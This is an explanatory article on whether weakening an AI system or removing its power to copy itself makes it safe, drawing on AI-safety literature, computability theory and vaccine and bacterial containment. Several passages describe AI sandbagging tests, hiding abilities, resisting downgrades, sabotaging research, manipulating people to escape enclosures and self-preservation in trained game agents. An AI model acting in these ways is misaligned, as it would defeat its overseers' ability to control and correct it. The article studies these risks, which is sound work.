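# Whether reducing a powerful machine's abilities, or removing its power to copy itself, makes it safe

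## What is meant by a downgrade and by removing self-reproduction

Researchers and policy bodies have proposed capability downgrades and the removal of self-replication for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that seem too powerful to run as they are. A *capability downgrade* is any deliberate reduction in what a system can do, for instance by giving it less computing power or training a particular skill out of it. *Self-replication* means that a system makes a working copy of itself without human help, and that the copy can do the same. Both measures leave the system running, and its owner hopes they will remove the danger while keeping it useful.

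Suppose a company runs a system that writes software and has become very good at breaking into other people's software. Customers depend on it, so the company does not want to shut it down. One engineer proposes running it on a tenth of the chips. Another proposes preventing it from ever starting a copy of itself elsewhere, so that the off switch keeps working. How much safety either proposal would add depends on exactly what the engineer changes, because "weaker" and "unable to reproduce" can each mean several quite different things.

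### What the machine consists of

A current AI system is built around a model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers called *weights*. The weights come from *training*, in which a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. Programmers do not write the skills in by hand, and the file has no index showing which weights hold which skill. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy.

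A model on its own only turns input into output, usually text into text. To act in the world it needs a *harness*, the software that lets it run commands, open files and use other tools. Developers can also *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This costs far less than the original training and can change the model's behaviour a good deal. Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and retrain the resulting *open-weight model*.

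*Capability* here means what a system can do when it tries and has suitable tools, not what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a computer virus but almost never do so.

### Four kinds of downgrade

Running a model on fewer or slower chips does not change its weights. The model can still reach the same answers, but it takes longer, or the operator can run fewer copies of it at once.

A smaller model has fewer weights. Developers either train it from scratch or train it to imitate a larger model's answers. It usually does worse than the larger model on many tasks, and developers have only rough control over which ones. The larger model stays on the company's disks unless someone deletes it.

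An operator can also limit how long a model reasons. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and on hard problems more steps tend to give better answers. Capping the number of steps therefore weakens the model, although the cap is only a software setting.

Targeting a particular skill is the only downgrade that addresses a chosen danger while trying to leave the model's other abilities intact. *Unlearning* gives a finished model further training meant to make it lose a skill or body of knowledge. In *data filtering*, the developer leaves the relevant material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

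### Four ways of removing self-replication

To copy itself, a model has to reach its own weights through the harness. It needs another computer with enough memory and suitable chips, and a network connection to move the files. It has to be able to install and start both the model and the harness on the other computer. It also has to attempt the copy. An operator can prevent copying by removing any one of these conditions.

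*No access to its own weights.* A model does not need to read its weight file to work. Other software loads the file, and the model receives input and returns output. The operator can therefore keep the file where no command from the harness can reach it.

To prevent copying, the operator runs the machine on an isolated computer, or on one that cannot reach any other computer able to hold a copy.

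*No skill at copying.* The developer trains the model so that it loses the skill to copy itself. Copying involves moving large files and starting programs on remote computers, which is everyday work for a system administrator, so this training is likely to remove useful skills too.

A model with *no inclination to copy* itself could do so, but its training has left it with a strong tendency to refuse or never to try. Strictly speaking, this training removes no capability. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, similarly distinguishes capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from "motivation selection", which restricts what it wants to do.

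### Removal, suppression and restriction

The eight measures differ most in what becomes of the ability itself.

*Removal* means the ability is gone, so getting it back takes about as much effort as learning it for the first time. A bakery that has lost its only recipe for a cake, and the only baker who knew it, has to work out the recipe again from scratch.

*Suppression* means that the system still has the ability but does not show it in ordinary use, as a teacher may know swear words but never use them in class.

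*Restriction* leaves the ability intact but uses filters, permissions or missing access to prevent its use, just as taking away a driver's car keys stops them from driving without reducing their skill.

| Measure | What becomes of the ability | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer or slower chips | Restriction | More chips, or more time |
| Smaller model | Removal, within the new model, of whatever it never learned | The larger model, or further training |
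| Less time to reason | Restriction | A change of setting |
| Skill trained away | Removal or suppression | Fine-tuning, cheaply in the case of suppression |
| No access to its own weights | Restriction | A leak, a theft or a mistaken permission |
| No network or spare hardware | Restriction | A connection to a suitable computer |
| No skill at copying | Removal or suppression | Fine-tuning, or a ready-made program that does the copying |
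| No inclination to copy | Suppression | Fine-tuning, an instruction, or a situation that training did not cover |

A restriction is not necessarily the weakest of these, since it can be very dependable and an engineer can inspect it. But it is part of the machine's surroundings, so a thief who steals the weights leaves the network rules and filters behind. If an ability had been removed from the weights, the stolen copy would lack it too. From the outside, however, removal looks just like suppression, because in both cases the model fails when asked to do the task.

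### Where the proposals come from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known early version of the downgrade in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it "stunting", meaning limiting a machine's abilities or the information it receives. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary from an online reading group on the book, lists stunting among his methods of capability control, along with boxing (cutting the machine's contact with the outside world), incentives and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown). It also mentions the worry that a machine limited enough to be safe may be of little use. A reader's comment below the summary divides stunting into limits on intellectual faculties, information, processing speed and memory, each of which a designer could set separately for each skill.

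Bostrom considered machines whose builders limit them early. According to an article on the site of IEET, a technology think tank, his reason was that a machine may be impossible to constrain once it is superintelligent. A downgrade reduces the abilities of a finished machine, so it happens later and works only if the machine is not yet superintelligent.

A more detailed design came from Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle the whole range of human intellectual tasks. The two computer scientists took their title phrase from chatbots that make typing errors on purpose and from video-game opponents that miss their first shot. They proposed to hold an AGI at or below human level by copying human limits into it:

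- *Storage.* They consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe, since the compressed text of the English Wikipedia takes about 12, and they point to Alan Turing's guess that 10⁷ binary digits might be enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation.
- *Working memory.* The machine may keep only two or three items in view at once, each of them a pointer to something in its slower long-term store.
- *Speed of decision.* The time for a choice should grow in proportion to the entropy of the options, as Hick's law describes for people. With *n* equally likely options the entropy is log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among 16 options (4 bits) would take twice as long as a choice among 4 (2 bits).
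- *Self-modification.* A built-in rule forbids the machine to rewrite its own code, and encryption of the code makes it harder to do so.
- *Biases.* The planning fallacy, for instance, should make the machine bad at planning a takeover.

Their paper proposes a design but reports no experiments, and its numbers are out of date. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, fourteen times what they would allow. Their reasoning about hardware holds up better. They use Bostrom's distinction between a machine that is faster than people, one that consists of many minds working together, and one whose thinking is of better quality, and they observe that a machine held to human speed could still think better than people. A cap on operations per second would not rule this out either, because the brain may not use its operations efficiently, and a better-organised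 machine could do more with fewer. They add that limiting the initial hardware achieves little if the machine can buy computing power online.

One step in the design looks circular. Trazzi and Yampolskiy answer the objection that the machine might talk people into changing its code by saying that it would be no cleverer than a human and so not persuasive enough. That reply relies on the downgrade to protect the ban on self-modification, which is itself meant to protect the downgrade. The reply is also doubtful because ordinary people talk one another into unwise things every day. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult, and that a machine so heavily constrained may not be generally intelligent at all. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) nevertheless treated "artificial stupidity" two years later as a paradigm of AI safety in its own right.

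Self-replication entered the discussion mainly through public statements. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference of AI researchers. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, but it does not ban such systems.

In 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on "red lines", limits that no AI system may cross. The first in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The statement counts both making an exact duplicate and creating a new system of similar or greater abilities as copying, so a machine that could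 not access its own weights but could train an equally capable system would still cross the line. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting, and the officials responded enthusiastically.

Later versions differ on whether they prohibit the ability to self-replicate or only the act, which matters for checking compliance. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a *behavioural* red line. A machine that could copy itself but never did would comply with that line, yet it would break the Beijing rule, which covers the ability itself. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign by civil society groups, also refers to systems "capable of" replicating without human authorization, but only as an illustration,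 and it endorses no particular line. At its launch, the campaign asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

Governments have since taken up the general theme. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to capable systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. Twenty-two political leaders have endorsed it, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), but the United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list. The call does not specify technical thresholds that would require intervention. Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged limits on the other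 half of the Beijing line, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### Whom the assurance has to hold against

The Beijing statement says developers should have to show that their systems will not cross its red lines, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) went further. It says that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced one is safe. It asks for a *safety case*, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community, along with independent audits.

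An outsider may want to restore the removed ability. This person may have downloaded an open-weight model or stolen a closed one, and can fine-tune it in private as often as they can afford. The model itself need not resist or conspire. Protection against such a person depends on how difficult the ability is to recover. Researchers measure this with a *relearning test*, in which they fine-tune the model after a removal and see how easily the ability returns.

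The other threat is a machine that does not cooperate. Training may leave a system with tendencies that its developers did not intend, including *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. A low score is then weak evidence that the system lacks an ability, so the tester has to attempt *elicitation*, which means trying to get the model to show the most it can do through skilful prompting or further training. The Beijing scientists addressed this difficulty with a separate red line, which says that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can cross the others.

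Protection against one threat may be worthless against the other. An isolated computer can contain an uncooperative machine, but it does not stop an employee from stealing the weights. The two threats can also combine, since a machine that lacks only a network connection may find a person willing to supply one.

### Four questions

For any downgrade, and for any removal of self-replication, the same four questions need an answer.

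A developer's announcement and lower test scores do not prove that a skill is gone, because the skill can still be in the weights.

A system may still be dangerous after both changes. Running on a tenth of its chips and unable to copy itself, the company's system from the beginning of this section might still break into a hospital's network from its one computer.

Fine-tuning, a better harness or a careless change of permissions can undo a downgrade or restore a machine's ability to copy itself. Any limit that depends on computing power weakens as chips get cheaper.

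Other people or machines may get round these limits. A human can copy the file for a machine that cannot copy itself, and a competitor can build a machine with no limits at all. *Superintelligence 13* raises the second possibility as an objection to capability control in general, because the controlled machine may fall behind an uncontrolled one built by somebody less careful.

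## What theory says about self-copying, and about the danger that remains without it

Mathematicians worked out how a machine could copy itself decades before anyone built an AI system that might do so. Engineers can use their results to tell which parts of this ability an operator can remove and what an inspector can hope to check. The results don't establish how much safer removal makes the machine, which depends on how fast copies multiply and what a single machine can do.

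### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

A machine that builds an exact copy of itself seems impossible at first, because it would need a complete plan of itself. The plan is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann got round this in his lecture *The general and logical theory of automata*. He imagined a machine in a reservoir full of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds, and gave it three units:

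- The *constructor* reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- The *copier* duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The *controller* has the constructor build the new machine, has the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

The description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. When the machine runs, the constructor builds three new units, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller joins the duplicate to the new units, which completes a second machine identical to the first. This avoids the endless regress because the machine uses the description both as a plan to follow and as an object to duplicate. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene.

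The machine needs a supply of parts to copy itself. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) pictures it on an endless lake among floating switches, girders, artificial hands, and tools for cutting and joining. The machine stores its description on a zigzag of girders, where a girder that sticks out stands for 1 and a gap for 0. Without the parts in the lake, it could build nothing, even with a perfect plan of itself.

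An AI system fits the same scheme. The description is its weights and the code of its harness, the copier is an ordinary file-copying command, and the constructor is the program that installs and starts the model. Rented computers take the place of the lake. None of these has to be inside the model.

Von Neumann also described a variant whose description includes an additional device, F. This machine copies itself and also builds F. An accidental change to the part of the description about F alters F without stopping the copying. Copying is therefore separable from the machine's other functions, and an engineer could remove it and leave a machine that still builds F, even if F is harmful.

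He also thought that machines below a certain level of complication can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce. A severe enough downgrade would therefore be enough to end self-replication. But for software, that level is very low. The computer scientist Fred Cohen, who experimented with self-spreading programs in the 1980s, reported in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that some took up less than 100 bytes, about as much as a line or two of text. Such programs can be short because the operating system already supplies the commands for reading and writing files.

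### A program that prints itself

Programs can reproduce their own code without any reservoir of parts. University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives this example in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. When Python fills in the template, it replaces `%r` with a value written out in quotation marks and `%%` with a single percent sign. The mark `\n` starts a new line.

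In the second line, `s % s` fills the template's blank, `%r`, with the template itself. Python writes `s = ` and then the complete template in quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. Python then starts a new line and writes `print(s % s)`, which reproduces the second. `print` displays both lines.

Like von Neumann's machine, the program uses the same text twice, once as a plan and once as an object to copy. It never opens the file that contains it, so an operator could not stop it from copying itself by blocking access to that file.

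The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the *recursion theorem*, in 1938. In its modern form it concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. For every program M there is a program Q that does whatever M would do if M received Q's own code along with the usual input. Q consists of three programs that run one after another:

1. P writes down a fixed text, namely the code of R followed by the code of M.
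2. R reads this text, works out the code of a program that would write exactly this text, and puts that code in front. The program it has worked out is P, so the complete code of P, R and M now stands in memory, and this is the code of Q.
3. M runs, with the code of Q and the original input x in front of it.

With ⟨Q⟩ for "the code of Q", the steps are x → ⟨RM⟩x → ⟨PRM⟩x = ⟨Q⟩x → M(⟨Q⟩x).

M can be any program. If M sends whatever code it receives to another computer and starts it there, Q is a self-replicating program. If M is a spreadsheet, Q is a spreadsheet that has access to its own code. According to the computer scientist Jean-Yves Marion, the study of self-reproducing machines centers on this theorem and on machines that can run any program.

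Kleene's theorem implies that any programming language general enough to express every computation contains programs that copy themselves. An engineer therefore cannot build a machine that runs arbitrary programs but cannot run self-copying ones. The theorem does not imply that every program can print itself. A language model that cannot reach its weight file cannot get its billions of weights from the theorem, and it could not type them out. An engineer can remove access to the weights, the materials for a copy (memory, chips and a connection), or the skill to carry it out.

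To stop a model with a general-purpose computer from copying its weights, an operator has to stop it from reading them. Cohen observed that a user with such a computer can copy any information they can read, so a rule that allows reading but forbids copying gives no protection. The operator can instead limit the system to particular functions. Cohen's example is a system that can only display files and never alter them, but he added that almost any system useful for science or software development needs general-purpose computing. A model without a harness is close to his display system, because it only answers questions and cannot run the programs it writes.

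### What an inspector cannot decide

An operator might want to keep the machine general and block only the programs that copy themselves. That would require a checker that recognises every such program, and Cohen proved that nobody can write one for computer viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered.

Suppose a checker can always tell correctly whether a program is a virus. Cohen then writes a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the checker answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the checker answers "not a virus", the program infects another program, so it is one. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be right.

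Cohen's definition is narrower than self-replication, since a program that copies itself onto an empty computer infects no other program. The argument still works if we replace "infects another program" with "copies itself to another computer". Kleene's theorem shows that the program can obtain its own code and pass it to the checker.

Monitoring programs' behavior does not solve the problem either. A *compiler* translates a program into a form that a computer can run. Cohen pointed out that a compiler used to produce a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, even though this is ordinary work. An AI agent that installs a model on a new server at its operator's request would look much the same as one that copies itself without permission.

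In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues extended this kind of argument from copying to harm in general. They started from the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing had proved that no program can do this for every program and every input.

Their proof supposes that a checker can decide whether any given program will harm people. For any program T, one can build a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, harms people. The new program does harm only if T stops, so the checker could tell whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible to solve. Their proof also assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and they conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

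These proofs rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. They leave open whether an engineer can get the right answer for one particular program or a limited family of programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, noted that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, although a virus can be designed to evade any particular scheme. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concluded that security engineers should redefine the problem and aim for solutions that work well in practice.

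A checker may also block any action it cannot confirm is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the control stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A control that sometimes stops harmless actions does not meet this definition, so their theorem does not rule it out. Such a control makes the machine less useful, and Cohen warned that cautious rules of this kind push a system step by step towards complete isolation.

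Engineers can also use *formal verification* to prove mathematically that a program has a given property. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that this works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They reject it for a superintelligence because such a machine would run general programs, take in the state of the world and work on problems like epidemics and poverty. That reason is a judgement about what people would want the machine to do, and their theorem does not prove it.

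It also assumes that the engineer must verify the machine itself. To prevent self-replication, the engineer can verify the surroundings instead, for example by proving that no command from the harness reaches the weight file. The surroundings can be small and simple even if the model is very large.

Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also use, shows why removing a machine's power to copy itself helps. The theorem states that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property when some programs have the property and others lack it. On a computer with no connection to any other, no program can copy itself elsewhere. Every program lacks that property, so the theorem doesn't apply. Cohen likewise called isolation the only provably safe policy against viruses, even though he had proved that nobody can detect them all.

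His proof of safety does not cover hidden routes for information, a gap he stated openly. He named the user as the route people most often overlook. An employee who steals the weights would also be a hidden route.

### How good the removal has to be

Partly removing a machine's ability to copy itself may be enough to stop copies from spreading. Suppose each copy makes *r* new copies on average before defenders find and delete it, and call this one round. Starting from a single copy, the expected number after *n* rounds is *r*ⁿ. If *r* is 1.5, the expected number after ten rounds is about 58. If *r* is 0.9, it is about 0.35, and the copies eventually die out. In that case, the total number of copies that ever exist, counting the original, averages ten, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10.

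| New copies per copy in each round | Expected copies after ten rounds | Share of new copies to prevent so that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | None |
| 1.5 | 58 | More than a third |
| 3 | 59,049 | More than two thirds |
| 10 | 10 billion | More than nine tenths |

The last column follows from the formula 1 − 1/*r*. If a copy makes five attempts per round and 30% succeed, *r* is 1.5. If an operator lowers the success rate to 18%, *r* falls to 0.9, below the threshold of 1, even though almost one attempt in five still succeeds. The same threshold applies to the spread of infectious diseases, and Cohen suggested that the mathematics used for them might also suit computer viruses.

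The calculation uses averages, but chance matters while there are only a few copies. If each copy makes a random number of new copies, averaging 1.5 and following a Poisson distribution (the usual model for such counts), a line started by one copy still has about a 42% chance of dying out. A single outbreak that dies out is therefore weak evidence that *r* is below 1.

*r* can also change while the program stays the same. It rises when defenders are slow. Cohen considered a virus that spreads with no visible effect until a set date, so nobody has a reason to delete the early copies. *r* would also jump if someone found a flaw in widely used software, because many copying attempts that used to fail would then succeed. A capable machine might look for such flaws itself. An operator who relies on the threshold therefore needs *r* to be well below 1. Researchers have only begun to measure how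 often AI models succeed in copying themselves.

### What one machine can still do

The growth calculation counts copies but not the harm each one does. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, lists hacking, deception and the control of weapons among the dangers of AI systems that never improve themselves, and adds that people could use such systems for bioterrorism. None of these dangers requires a second copy, so a machine whose line will die out could still cause a disaster.

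The operator may also make the copies. A company starts more copies of its model whenever demand grows, and developers already run agents in large numbers. Salib, a legal scholar, warns that people might in effect create a superintelligence if they ran millions of copies of a human-level AI and let them coordinate freely. Removing self-replication would not prevent this, because it stops only the copies that nobody authorised.

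A machine that cannot copy itself may find a substitute. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) points out that a machine designed to switch itself off might first launch other powerful AI systems, for instance to make sure that it stays off. He also notes that a machine confined to exchanging text with people might manipulate them into acting for it in the outside world. A machine with money could also hire people to do so.

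A substitute can be less capable than the original. A short conventional program is enough to keep sending fraudulent messages after the operator has shut the machine down. The Beijing statement on red lines counts a new system of similar ability as a copy, but even that broad definition does not cover a much simpler program that does one harmful job.

### The stunting dilemma

These remaining dangers are a reason to reduce a machine's abilities as well as remove its power to copy itself. But Bostrom, who called reducing a machine's abilities "stunting", saw a dilemma in it, because too much stunting makes the machine useless and too little leaves it dangerous.

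The dilemma is sharpest when a single setting controls all of the machine's abilities. Let *u* be the lowest level of ability at which the machine can do its job, and *d* the lowest level at which it is dangerous. A setting that is both useful and safe exists only if *u* is lower than *d*, and the designer has to know both levels well enough to choose a setting between them. A chess program can play better than any human without being able to do anything else, so the gap is wide. For a system that finds flaws in software there may be no gap, because the skill needed to find and repair a flaw is also the skill needed to find and exploit it.

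How far Bostrom's dilemma holds depends on the job. Designers have more chances to make a machine that can do the job without being dangerous if they can adjust its skills separately than if they can only reduce its hardware. Adjusting skills separately helps less if the danger comes from general abilities such as planning and persuasion, which a great many jobs require.

Conitzer notes that a machine with no contact with the outside world would be useful only for testing whether it can escape. He also considers letting the machine work in isolation, then shutting it down and reading its results. This is still risky, since the machine might have written the results to trick its readers into restarting it outside the enclosure.

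Conitzer's own proposal avoids having to choose the level in advance. He places the machine inside a weak enclosure, which sits inside a strong one, and puts an off switch between the two. The machine's primary goal is to be switched off, and its ordinary work is a secondary goal. The designer builds the weak enclosure so that any worrying ability provides a way out. For example, the designer could set up a public website that opens the weak enclosure after a single visit. A machine that can reach the internet, or can persuade a person to do so, would then use that ability to switch itself off.

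Conitzer acknowledges that the proposal may fail in several ways. The designer may forget a dangerous ability and provide no exit for it. Training may leave the machine with goals other than the one its designer intended. An operator whose machine keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the weak enclosure, a little more each time, until the machine does its job. The owner of a machine with reduced abilities faces a similar temptation to restore them, especially when a competitor sells a stronger machine.

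### Whether a machine would try

Whether a machine would copy itself, or look for a substitute, depends on its goals as well as its abilities. The word "wants" is shorthand here. Salib notes that such words can be metaphors, as long as the machine acts as if it had goals.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to seek many of the same things, including survival and resources. Researchers now call this *instrumental convergence*. Conitzer quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Money and computing power also help with almost any goal.

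Copying itself helps a machine survive and gain resources, since a copy elsewhere keeps running after the original has stopped, and many copies do more work than one. If Omohundro is right, preventing self-replication removes one way to get survival and resources but leaves the machine's reasons for seeking them, which makes it more likely to try other ways.

His argument assumes that the machine has a goal, plans ahead to achieve it and would achieve less if switched off. A system that carries out one request and stops may not fit this description. But a modest goal does not guarantee safety. Salib describes a machine that has to clean exactly one room and consumes vast resources rechecking its work, because it can never be certain that the room is clean.

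A different goal can reverse the reasoning. Conitzer's machine aims to be switched off, so survival is no use to it, although it might still gather power to bring about its shutdown.

The experimental support that Conitzer and Salib cite comes from games. Conitzer mentions agents trained to seek novelty, which avoided dying because death returned them to the familiar beginning. Salib mentions programs that crashed a game when they were about to lose, because their training penalised defeat. Training can therefore produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation in a narrow setting, but neither case involved copying or a language model.

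Salib accepts instrumental convergence but uses it to argue against one of its usual conclusions, that a capable machine would improve itself. An improved version might have different goals and displace the original, just as a powerful AI might displace people. A machine able to recognize this risk would not improve itself until it knew how to make the improved version share its goals.

He gives a reason to expect the goals to differ. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys. They then put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, and it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Training had rewarded it only for opening chests, yet it had come to treat the keys as valuable too. A machine that trained its own successor could not be sure what that successor would value.

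The argument also requires abilities to appear in a certain order. Salib expects a machine to be able first to recognise the risk, then to improve itself, and finally to achieve *alignment*, which here means giving the improved machine the intended goals, because he thinks each ability is harder than the one before. A machine that could improve itself before it could recognise the risk would have no reason to hold back, and one that had already mastered alignment could improve itself without that risk.

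The argument is weaker for copying, because an exact copy starts with the same goals as the original. Salib replies that those goals may refer to the machine itself. If machine A wants to maximise the metal that *A* bends, its copy wants to maximise the metal that the copy bends, so the two compete for supplies. He thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. If A instead wants as much bent metal as possible, whichever machine bends it, the copy is an ally. It is especially valuable when A expects to be switched off, since the copy can keep bending metal.

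The disagreement about copying depends on whether a machine's goals concern its own actions or the state of the world. Operators have no simple way to find this out. Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to determine which subordinate goals an AI system had developed. A system could also copy itself without any motive of its own, either because a user told it to or by mistake.

Even if Salib is right, the cautious machine he describes would be hard to control. It avoids improving itself so that a successor won't displace it, and he suggests that it might sabotage human research for the same reason, by corrupting data or planting errors in code. It would also have a reason to resist a downgrade, or to hide abilities from its testers, because a downgrade would leave it less able to achieve its goals. An operator who has verified that the machine cannot reach its weights can rule out that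 way of copying itself without knowing its goals, but would need to know them to judge how hard it will look for another way.

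## Removed reproduction in biology and engineering, and the assurance demanded there

Vaccine makers and biologists have decades of experience removing the ability to reproduce from viruses and bacteria. They have also measured how often the removal fails, so their record shows what failure rates people have accepted and how they checked them. Engineers who expected to build self-copying machines out of molecules argued that nobody needs to build in the ability in the first place.

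### The Cutter polio vaccine

An *inactivated* vaccine contains virus that can no longer multiply but still trains the immune system. Jonas Salk's team developed one against polio, and the United States approved it in 1955. According to *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines*, manufacturers make it by growing large quantities of three dangerous strains of poliovirus and treating them with formalin, a formaldehyde solution. The vaccine is safe only if the treatment disables practically every virus particle.

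At Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, some of the virus survived. About 400,000 people received the firm's vaccine within ten days in mid-April 1955, and about 120,000 doses contained live virus, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Because the virus could still multiply, it spread from vaccinated children to their families. It reached at least 220,000 people, including 100,000 household contacts, severely paralysed 164 and killed ten. *The Cutter Incident* (Fitzpatrick, 2006) instead reports 40,000 cases of polio and 200 children with some degree of paralysis.

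*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the affair, describes several causes that combined. The manufacturers did not fully understand the inactivation process. One of the three virus strains was extremely virulent. A switch to glass filters at a critical step looked trivial but had enormous consequences. The safety tests were not sensitive enough to detect the remaining live virus. Cutter had followed all the available guidelines and released only lots that passed the recommended tests.

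Inactivation is hard to confirm because the last survivors are rare. Suppose a treatment disables nine tenths of the remaining live virus in each hour. After ten hours one particle in ten billion is still live, which may be too few for any test to find. The manufacturer then has to extrapolate from the earlier decline it could measure, and the extrapolation fails if a few particles are better protected, for instance inside a clump.

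Testing samples from a batch has a similar weakness. If one dose in a thousand contains live virus and an inspector tests 300 doses with a perfect test, the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. A batch of 100,000 doses would probably pass with about 100 infectious doses in it.

Doctors discovered the failure by monitoring people who had received the vaccine. Paralysis began four to ten days after the injection and usually started in the injected arm, which is less common in natural polio. Idaho typically had about 11 cases between April and June. In 1955 it had 88, and investigators attributed 84 of them to the vaccine. Fitzpatrick recounts that within a month the authorities had to abandon the first mass vaccination programme. Monitoring worked because the harm appeared quickly and in a recognisable pattern, and it would have been much less effective against a failure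 that stayed hidden for a year.

A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent but was liable for breaching an implied warranty that the vaccine was safe. The disaster also led to the modern US federal rules for making vaccines.

### Viruses without the genes for copying

Inactivation damages a finished virus, but biologists can also build a virus without the genes it needs to copy itself. Gene therapies and some vaccines use such a virus, called a *viral vector*, to carry a useful gene into a patient's cells. The virus cannot multiply there.

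To produce the vector in quantity, manufacturers grow it in cells that carry the viral genes its designers removed. Occasionally a vector exchanges genetic material with one of these cells and recovers the missing genes, and it can then copy itself in a patient too. These exchanges usually happen where the sequences match, so designers make them rarer by leaving as little matching sequence as possible between the vector and the genes in the cells.

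The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a small number of viruses that have regained the ability to copy themselves. For vectors based on adenoviruses, a family that commonly causes colds, it recommends a maximum of one such *replication-competent* particle in 30 billion. A dose of 60 billion particles could contain two and still meet this limit. The limit suits a virus that most people's immune systems can handle, but it would be far too lax for a virus that could start an epidemic from a single particle.

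An AI model without access to its weights is in a similar position to the vector. Its operator must keep the weights nearby to run it, so a mistake could always give the model access to them.

### Bacteria that depend on their keepers

Bacteria with altered genes can make drugs and fuels, and biologists would like to use some of them outdoors. To stop the bacteria from spreading, designers make them depend on something that only their keepers supply. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* describes an early example, a strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* called χ1776, which lacked three working genes and so needed two nutrients from outside.

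Dependence on a natural nutrient is a weak barrier because other organisms make the same nutrient. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* points out that both the nutrients and the genes for making them occur in the environment. An escaped bacterium may find the nutrient in the soil, take up what neighbouring organisms release, or acquire the missing gene from them.

A *kill switch* is a mechanism that destroys the cell when a chosen signal is absent. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes an *E. coli* strain that has a poison and can make the antidote only when given a synthetic amino acid, a building block of proteins. Mutations break this arrangement fairly often. The researchers estimated 1.4 escapes per 100,000 cell divisions, or one in about 71,000. A single cell can produce that many descendants in about sixteen doublings.

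In 2015 two groups reported much stronger barriers, again using synthetic amino acids. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues redesigned six essential genes in *E. coli* so that their proteins fail without an amino acid of unusual size and shape, because ordinary amino acids do not fit properly in its place.

Rovner and colleagues started from a strain in which one three-letter "word" of the genetic code was free for a new meaning. They inserted this word into several essential genes and had the cell read it as a synthetic amino acid. Without that amino acid, the cell cannot complete the proteins those genes encode. One strain with the word in three essential genes grew well and had an escape frequency too low to detect, according to *Genetic Code Expansion*.

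Several changed genes are better than one because a cell has to get round all of them. If each barrier fails independently in one cell in 100,000, two barriers both fail in one cell in ten billion. But one mutation could defeat every barrier if it made the cell read the special word as an ordinary amino acid. Rovner's group also deleted a gene involved in reading the code, which closes one such route that adding a fourth gene with the same word would have left open.

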